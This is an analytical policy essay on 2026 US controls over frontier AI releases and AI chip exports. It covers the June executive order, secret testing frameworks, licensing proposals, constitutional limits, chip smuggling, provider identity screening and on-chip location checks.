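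The White House began to influence model releases before it had a procedure for doing so. In the spring of 2026 it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its first Mythos model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The newsletter quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

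A draft executive order in May would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. Trump canceled the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as PBS reports. The order he signed on June 2 reduced the period to 30 days. It appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and sets out four steps:

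1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, decides this with a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
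4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can find and fix their weaknesses early.

The 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for the public release that follows. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring it under the order.

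Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore doesn't create a licensing requirement, but it expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, Lutnick relied on one of those laws, ECRA, to require a license for Anthropic's models.

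OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before announcing the model on June 26. The company had planned a general launch but, at the government's request, first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it helped develop "a repeatable process for future model releases". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

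This was a staged release, in which selected users get a model before the public does. Developers sometimes choose to do this because early users can find flaws while a mistake affects few people. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for the first stage and decided when it could end. The public got the model only 12 days after the selected users did, but OpenAI had no published standard it could have used to predict the delay.

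Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is a persuasive account of the pressure OpenAI faced, but there is still a legal difference. Exporting a controlled chip without a license is a crime, whereas the administration has cited no law that OpenAI would have broken by launching GPT-5.6 without approval. To stop the launch, the department would have had to send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received, with the same doubtful legal basis.

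### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was finished but did not release the document, the testing measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

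Some companies had an advantage because they had read the secret AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer that doesn't know the criteria can't design its tests around them or tell investors how long a release will take.

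The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September the government gave it 132 pages with nearly all of the text blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement in the lawsuit. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

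The government has a good reason to keep some of the tests secret. If the exact questions were public, developers could train a model to fail them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Neither risk explains why the government also withholds the deadlines, the names of the deciding officials and any procedure for challenging a decision, all of which BIS publishes for chips.

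### How the two procedures compare

| | Chip licenses | Models under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published thresholds and review policies, though BIS can add requirements by letter | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Deadline | 90 days, with pauses | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no limit in the order before public release |
| Reasons | BIS explains a planned refusal to the applicant | The order requires none |
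| Appeal | To the Under Secretary who heads BIS | None in the order |
| Court review | ECRA excludes most of it | The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court |

A chip applicant has more protection, but the public learns little about individual licenses because ECRA keeps applications confidential. The Commerce Department must provide this information to Congress when the chair or senior minority member of an appropriate committee asks for it, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. Mast published the China records under ECRA, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the statute's history. The June order gives committees no equivalent right to see how the government decided on a model.

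The two procedures also differ in what happens when the government is slow to respond. Chips can't be exported until BIS grants a license, so a slow review holds them back. Under the June order, a developer may formally release its model if the government doesn't respond, but in practice it has to consider how officials might react. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the June 12 order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

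Politics has influenced chip licensing despite the published criteria. The administration changed its H20 policy during trade talks and twice asked for a share of the revenue. But outsiders could see that the policy had changed and the chip had not. With models, they can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that the technique used against Fable 5 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available.

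In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, and a White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Besides repairing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic agreed in the settlement to report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations, according to the Atlantic Council. Such terms would be conditions on a chip license, but here the two sides negotiated them privately while Anthropic's products were off the market.

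### State laws that require no permission

California, New York and Illinois regulate advanced models without deciding whether a developer may release them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

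New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed the ban. Even under that version, developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing the state's approval, and faced a penalty later if they were wrong.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own safety rules, which is hard to establish from what the company writes about itself.

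These laws would not have delayed Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. They apply to both domestic and foreign users, and they create a public record that regulators and competitors can check. A federal official who wanted to stop a release could use that record as evidence. But a report filed within 72 hours comes too late if the incident is the publication of dangerous model weights.

### Proposals for a public process

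In June, Anthropic asked for a law creating a process to block unsafe releases. Several policy experts have since proposed what such a law should contain.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for Congress to create an independent agency that would review advanced models for 30 days before release. The agency would have to issue written findings, and outside evaluators would check its work. In an emergency the agency could investigate for 72 hours and impose a temporary restriction. The restriction would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days, and the developer could challenge it in court.

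Under Rasser's plan, the remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow flaw in the safeguards, the agency might require a repair and monitoring. For a more serious risk, it could limit who uses the model or require the developer to keep better logs. It would order a shutdown only in the worst cases. The plan would have given officials more choices in June.

The agency would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Rasser reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five developers, but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

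Under the Atlantic Council proposal, BIS would remain in charge of enforcement but could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria, including what separates a repairable bug from a national emergency. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. According to the proposal, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can be used to punish them.

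That proposal sets too strict a standard for suspending public access to a model, because the government would first have to find "broad, ongoing harm." Officials with strong evidence that a model could disable hospital networks would have to wait until someone used it to do so. A standard based on likely and serious harm would still require evidence but would let them act in time.

The Center for American Progress also accepts that the President may need a temporary power to restrict models. Whichever law the government uses, the Center wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. These safeguards would also cover open-weight models. The Center worries that a president could otherwise favor a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model.

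### The case against licensing

The R Street Institute opposes any use of export controls on models. It argues that letting the government disable an American product without notice encourages other countries to develop their own models or buy from someone else. It also expects later administrations to use the power against companies they dislike. A statute with public criteria, written reasons and court review would address much of the concern about political misuse. It would do less to reassure other countries, because a foreign hospital that depends on an American model could still lose it under a lawful order.

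Another concern is that the 30-day review could delay releases. Rasser replies that it would run alongside the testing developers already do and would cost less than unpredictable shutdowns. The review can overlap with testing only if the model is nearly finished when the review begins. Developers often keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch, so the agency would need to decide which changes were large enough to restart the review.

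Rasser also argues that official approval could help American companies sell abroad. His example is FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use and lets agencies reuse one another's security reviews. But FedRAMP is also known for long and expensive reviews, which could burden small companies more than large ones, and a model licensing agency could have the same effect.

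This is part of a wider worry that established developers would capture the agency and use it to keep out competitors. Rasser answers that the present system is worse, because the June order began when Amazon, which sells AI models itself, reported privately to a cabinet secretary. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, and several competing evaluators. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the people best qualified to test advanced models often come from the companies that make them.

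A voluntary system avoids some of these drawbacks but can miss the most dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. A mandatory system would stop developers from opting out but would increase the hacking risk.

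### Constitutional limits

A law that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, and courts are very suspicious of such laws when they apply to speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film and bore the burden of proof. A model licensing law that covered protected speech might have to meet similar conditions.

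Courts have applied these ideas to export controls on software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without a license. It found that the export rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate time limits and court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding, but it is still a useful guide to the arguments a developer would make.

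The government could reasonably reply that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's billions of numerical weights that way. It could also say that it is regulating what a model can do, such as break into a computer, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. This argument is strongest when the government limits a specific dangerous capability, and it would fail if approval depended on the model's political answers.

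An informal system is still subject to the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had no power to ban books but had pressured distributors to stop selling certain ones. The Court reaffirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. A developer that agreed to a delay under pressure could rely on these cases if it could show both a threat and an effect on protected speech. It would also have to be willing to sue the government that will review its future models.

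A licensing agency would also need a statute that clearly authorizes it, because an executive order would not satisfy the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech invoked the doctrine in its lawsuit, and that it was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs.

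A developer that has already launched a model has customers and contracts, and under the Constitution's guarantee of due process it has a stronger claim to notice and a hearing than a developer still asking for permission. Congress could reduce uncertainty by stating when a developer gains a right to keep offering its model and what the government must prove to take that right away.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing. Their developers have the strongest free-speech claim, because they publish the model itself. The government also has the strongest reason to review these models before release, since it can order a company to switch off a hosted model but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

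## Checking who the buyer or user is

Many license requirements depend on who will receive a chip, and they fail if the buyer lies or passes the chip on. BIS leaves most of the checking to sellers and visits a small share of buyers after delivery. Smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, according to the main estimates. A company that hosts an AI model has far more customers than a chip seller and knows less about each of them, but it can see what they do with the model and cut off their access immediately.

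### Before a chip ships

A seller checks everyone in the transaction against the government's lists of restricted parties and usually asks the buyer for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the chips, where and for what. For most licensed sales to China above $50,000, the buyer must get this statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. A buyer can still lie, but prosecutors can then use the statement as evidence.

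The seller must also look for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Examples include a buyer who refuses to discuss how it will use the product, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS published more red flags for AI chips, including buyers with no record of purchasing advanced chips before the controls began and data centers that can't show they have enough power and cooling to run the chips. A seller who notices a red flag has to find an innocent explanation before going ahead. Ignoring a red flag can count as the "knowledge" that makes a sale illegal.

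Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips Alibaba reportedly used, showed several of these signs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rule on sales to Chinese companies abroad. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and had never run a data center. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without a license because the buyer was nominally Singaporean.

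Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a genuine start-up might also have had no customers in its first month. To tell whether the company was genuine, a seller would have had to find out who was providing the money and directing the orders, which a signed statement and a list of names don't show.

### The Entity List and its gaps

BIS usually refuses licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List, but the list works only if BIS keeps it up to date, because a listed company can set up a new company under another name. BIS added 465 entries in 2023. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that BIS had added none since October 9, 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. When BIS listed Megaspeed in November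 2026, Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to it for 17 months.

In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with renamed subsidiaries through the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Listed companies' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule also covers the third.

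The Affiliates Rule made sellers responsible for tracing ownership. If a seller knew that a buyer had a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of that owner's share, the seller needed a license, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027.

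The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because companies with a Chinese parent need a license for advanced chips anyway. It matters more for companies on the Entity List that are based outside China. If Megaspeed opened a subsidiary in the Philippines, where most buyers need no license, the subsidiary would not be on the Entity List during the suspension. A seller who knew that the chips would go to Megaspeed would still break the law.

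Chinese companies can also buy chips through their American branches, since a sale inside the United States is not an export. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that sellers therefore need no license to supply Aivres, the American affiliate of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. In August 2026 two senators proposed a bill that would make BIS review whether such affiliates can get products that their parent companies can't, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

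### Visits after delivery

BIS calls a visit to a buyer an end-use check. A specialist picks a shipment from trade records and asks an officer, usually one posted at an embassy, to visit the site. The officer looks for the goods and judges whether the buyer is using them as declared. A supervisor then rates the check favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer couldn't complete it, unverified.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It carried out 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, so AI chips account for only some of them.

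Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of the visits. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there were 11 of these officers. The head of BIS had testified in June 2025 that there were 12, and asked for 30 (Axios, 2025). That works out to roughly 135 to 150 visits per officer in the year, often across several countries. Dozens of countries have no assigned officer, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026). BIS has requested another 40 officers abroad for fiscal year 2027, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

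The best evidence on the quality of these checks comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The auditors examined 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible shipments to Russia and Belarus. BIS had rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS tries to pick suspicious shipments to check, so these figures don't show how common diversion is among all exports.

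The auditors found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year and chooses them poorly. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist searched the past 12 months of records and another searched the past five years. Most specialists did not indicate that they followed the agency's guide for choosing what to check.

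BIS also failed to act on some of the results. It opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. It never added 15 of the 94 unverified cases to an internal watch list that triggers closer screening, and it took 706 days to add another. The audit was about Russia rather than AI chips, but chip checks depend on the same small group of officers and outdated software.

Since October 2022, BIS has put companies that fail to schedule a visit in time on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for them to buy American goods. In 2023 it added 63 parties to the list, including 31 in China that had not scheduled visits promptly, according to Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official at the time.

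### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many others went undetected. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would account for about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training models that year, with a full range of 1 to 40 percent.

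Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all years through 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence, and the median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The bottom of the range would be right only if reporters and prosecutors had found nearly everything, which is unlikely for a crime people take care to hide. The top depends much more on assumptions about undiscovered cases.

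Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Traders may have hidden the missing $3.2 billion from Malaysian customs. But countries also classify and value goods differently, and not every server contains AI chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it on its own.

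### Prosecutions and fines

The largest case so far began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors also allege that the group set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. If so, counting the servers during a visit may prove little unless the inspector also switches them on.

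Two smaller cases show how the trade works inside the United States. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using a sham real-estate company to buy chips. An order for supercomputer parts from a real-estate company is a clear red flag for a seller. Two shipments with a total of 400 A100s reached China, and agents stopped two later ones.

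BIS has also fined companies that broke the rules without smuggling. Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for supplying chip-design tools to listed Chinese parties. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to another listed company. Peters (2026), the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the Applied Materials fine was the legal maximum and that the maximum was too low.

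The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A reseller who buys a server for $200,000 and sells it to a smuggler for $300,000 makes $100,000 and risks a fine of at most $600,000. Such sales are therefore profitable on average unless BIS catches and fully fines at least one in six. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American agents can arrest.

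Slow investigations also help smugglers. The Inspector General found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and prosecutors have five years to bring charges under ECRA. One of the Senate bills from August 2026 would extend the deadline for charges to ten years.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgment of the problem.

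Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. But Nvidia mostly sells to computer makers, which build its chips into servers and sell them to data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025.

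In his prepared remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Both statements may be accurate, but the first covers only what Nvidia believed about its own customers. Nvidia's no-sell list didn't bind the computer makers further down the chain, and BIS took another year and a half to impose a restriction that did. Huang also didn't tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which the Council's Chris McGuire considers the most important thing for investigators to find out.

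### What a model provider can check

Chip sellers have at most a few thousand large customers, while a popular AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom sign up with an email address. Reddie observes that model providers are becoming gatekeepers for a strategic technology and must judge users' intent, although their commercial interests don't always match the government's. Providers have five main kinds of evidence.

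| Evidence | What the provider learns | How a forbidden user can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The approximate location of the connection | A VPN, which routes the connection through another country |
| Payment | A name and the country of the card or bank | Someone else's card, or a reseller |
| Company ownership | Headquarters and main shareholders | A shell company with a stand-in owner |
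| Identity document | A name and, from a passport, a nationality | A forged or borrowed document |
| Pattern of use | Subjects, volume and timing of requests | Many accounts that each look ordinary |

The information a provider needs depends on the rule. A ban on use in China calls for location checks, while a ban on Chinese companies calls for ownership records. The June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on nationality, which neither location checks nor ownership records reveal. A California driver's license doesn't reveal it either, because permanent residents and foreign students can hold one. For a deemed export, BIS looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a provider may need to know about more than one passport.

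Some providers already ask for identity documents. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it slower and more expensive to open accounts in bulk. But the check identifies only the person who submits the ID, not the staff or customers who later use the account.

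### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer checks. The companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer, keep records of payments and network addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

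With these records, the government could at least have learned which Chinese companies were renting chips in the United States, a practice the November 2026 rule still allows. The proposal would not have covered ordinary use of a hosted model, because it applied to services on which customers run their own software.

BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The rule was based on two executive orders. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the source of the duty to report training runs, but left in place his own 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers. In June 2026 Representative Moolenaar was still saying that his Cloud Security Act would introduce identity checks, so the rule had evidently not taken effect.

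The cloud industry objected to the cost and feared that foreign customers would move to providers that asked fewer questions. Small customers are more likely to do so, because they can rent elsewhere more easily than a developer that needs thousands of advanced chips. A rule limited to large rentals would have covered most of the training runs that worried BIS and spared most customers the paperwork.

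### Bans by ownership and lists of approved users

Providers have set their own restrictions. OpenAI began blocking API connections from China in July 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that its service to Chinese business customers would not change. A ban by the developer therefore has limited effect if another company can sell the same model under different terms.

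Anthropic went further in September 2025 by banning companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other places it doesn't serve. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group can't avoid it through a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The ownership test resembles the Affiliates Rule, but it covers all majority-Chinese-owned companies, and Anthropic has kept it in force. But Anthropic can't compel a customer to disclose its owners, and a customer that lies about them breaks a contract rather than an export rule.

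Providers of models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic with Mythos, have started to approve users instead of excluding them. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which helps security professionals who verify their identity with work that its models might otherwise refuse. Companies can apply on behalf of their whole security team.

Approval suits this kind of model because the legitimate users are a fairly small group that can explain why they need it. A hospital's security team can show where it works, while an intruder has to invent an employer or steal someone's account. But approval also excludes people with good reasons and few credentials, such as independent researchers who look for software flaws in their spare time. An approved organization can also have a dishonest employee, so the provider still has to watch how people use the model.

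### Why screening everyone produces so many errors

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to forbidden users. Its screening system detects 95 percent of the forbidden accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These figures are invented, and the detection rate is high for users who are trying to hide.

The system correctly flags 9,500 accounts. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,990,000, which is 999,900, so only about one flag in 106 is correct. If an employee needed 15 minutes to review each flag, the provider would need about 126 people working full time for a year. If the provider closed every flagged account without review, it would cut off nearly a million lawful users.

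The results improve if the provider checks only a group in which forbidden users are more common. The second row below assumes that a million accounts use the model heavily, including 8,000 of the forbidden users. The third assumes that 50,000 accounts have applied for advanced hacking tools, including 2,000 forbidden users.

| Accounts checked | Forbidden accounts among them | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Forbidden accounts missed overall |
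|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 10,000 | 9,500 | 999,900 | 0.9% | 500 |
| 1 million heavy users | 8,000 | 7,600 | 9,920 | 43% | 2,400 |
| 50,000 applicants for hacking tools | 2,000 | 1,900 | 480 | 80% | 8,100 |

A narrow check wrongly flags fewer people, but it also misses more forbidden users. In the third row the provider misses 8,100, but 8,000 of them never applied for the hacking tools and can't use them. The other 100 get access to the dangerous version. A narrow check works well if the provider can keep the dangerous capability inside the group it checks, but poorly if the ordinary model is nearly as useful to an attacker.

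A second check on the flagged accounts would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 9,000 forbidden accounts and 10,000 lawful ones would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, a Chinese student in Toronto who pays with a Shanghai bank card may fail both a payment check and a language check for the same innocent reason.

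Chips have far fewer buyers than AI models have users, and each large order is worth enough to justify hours of research. In the Inspector General's sample, 132 of 676 checks, or about 20 percent, ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, even though BIS had chosen its targets by hand and without a consistent method.

### Resold access and shell companies

A forbidden user can get access without an account by sending requests through a reseller. The reseller opens many accounts in permitted countries, connects them to its own server and charges customers for each request. The provider sees a customer in Singapore or Los Angeles and never learns who sent the request. In February 2026 Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so closing one would have made almost no difference. The network also mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic.

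Shell companies are also cheaper to use for models than for chips. A chip smuggler needs a warehouse, a freight company and customs papers, and each leaves a trace investigators can follow. A shell company that buys model access needs a registration, a bank card and a website. It can start with a small account and grow slowly, as a real business would.

Many lawful companies also pass their users' requests to a provider's model, because they build products on it. A translation app may have users in fifty countries, and the provider usually sees only the app's account. The provider can require such customers to screen their own users, as BIS does with Chinese buyers of the H200, but it can't easily tell whether they do.

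Resold access is still less valuable than a smuggled chip, which the buyer owns and can run for years without further help from the seller. A buyer of resold access depends on accounts that the provider may close at any moment, and replacing them takes time and money. The buyer also has to let a stranger read its requests, which a military contractor or intelligence service might not accept.

### Privacy and lawful foreign users

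To check everyone's identity, a provider or its contractor has to collect copies of millions of passports and driver's licenses, which thieves may steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting each document after the check and keeping only the result, but it then has less evidence if the government later asks why it approved an account.

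Monitoring how people use a model raises a different privacy problem, because users paste in medical records, contracts and unpublished code. A provider could have software scan requests and let employees read only those it flags. But if the software wrongly flagged a million requests, employees would still read a great deal of private material.

Lawful foreign users would bear most of the burden. A person who writes in Chinese, travels often and uses a VPN to get around censorship looks suspicious on several measures in the first table of checks. Refugees may have no valid passport, and some countries' documents are hard for foreign companies to verify. Chip checks rarely affect individuals this way, since the buyer is nearly always a company with lawyers and accountants.

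The rule also determines whether blocking a particular user is a mistake. If the law forbids access by Chinese companies, a provider that blocks the student in Toronto has made an error and should correct it on appeal. Under an order like the one in June, the provider would have been right to block the student, and a perfect identity check would have blocked everyone the order covered.

### What the provider gains by seeing every request

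Because a model provider sees every request, it keeps getting new evidence about its users. Someone who passed every check at sign-up may later spend three nights looking for flaws in a power company's network. The provider can then ask for an explanation, restrict the account to a weaker model or close it, all within seconds and without a foreign government's permission. By contrast, after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the chips Megaspeed already had could keep running.

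Providers can therefore tolerate more mistakes at sign-up than chip sellers can. It makes sense for them to let most people in after light checks, watch for signs of misuse, and require documents only from the few who use the model heavily or want access to its dangerous abilities. The million-flag problem would be much smaller if a flag led to a request for more information instead of a closed account.

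However, the advantage belongs to whoever runs the servers, which may not be the developer. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, Bedrock, and says that model developers can't see its customers' requests. Anthropic must rely on Amazon to notice misuse. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider deletes requests immediately, so it can't look back over weeks of activity for a pattern.

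Monitoring is most useful against misuse that takes time, such as a long break-in or a campaign to collect millions of answers. It does much less against a user who needs one working piece of attack code, because the provider can't take back the answer even if it closes the account a minute later.

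## Restrictions built into the chip

Once a customer has an AI chip, its manufacturer usually can't tell where it is or stop it from working. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that BIS has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through many countries and companies. Some lawmakers therefore want the chips to report their own location. Some researchers would go further and make chips stop working without a current license. A company that hosts an AI model already has this kind of control, because the model runs on its own servers.

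### How a chip can show where it is

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number unique to each chip that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a location check that uses this key:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can verify the source.
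2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time. The delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. The formula divides by two because the signal travels in both directions.

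Timing a chip's answer can show that the chip is outside mainland China, but not that it is inside. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,900 kilometers away. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of China, but it could also be in nearby Johor on a slow connection.

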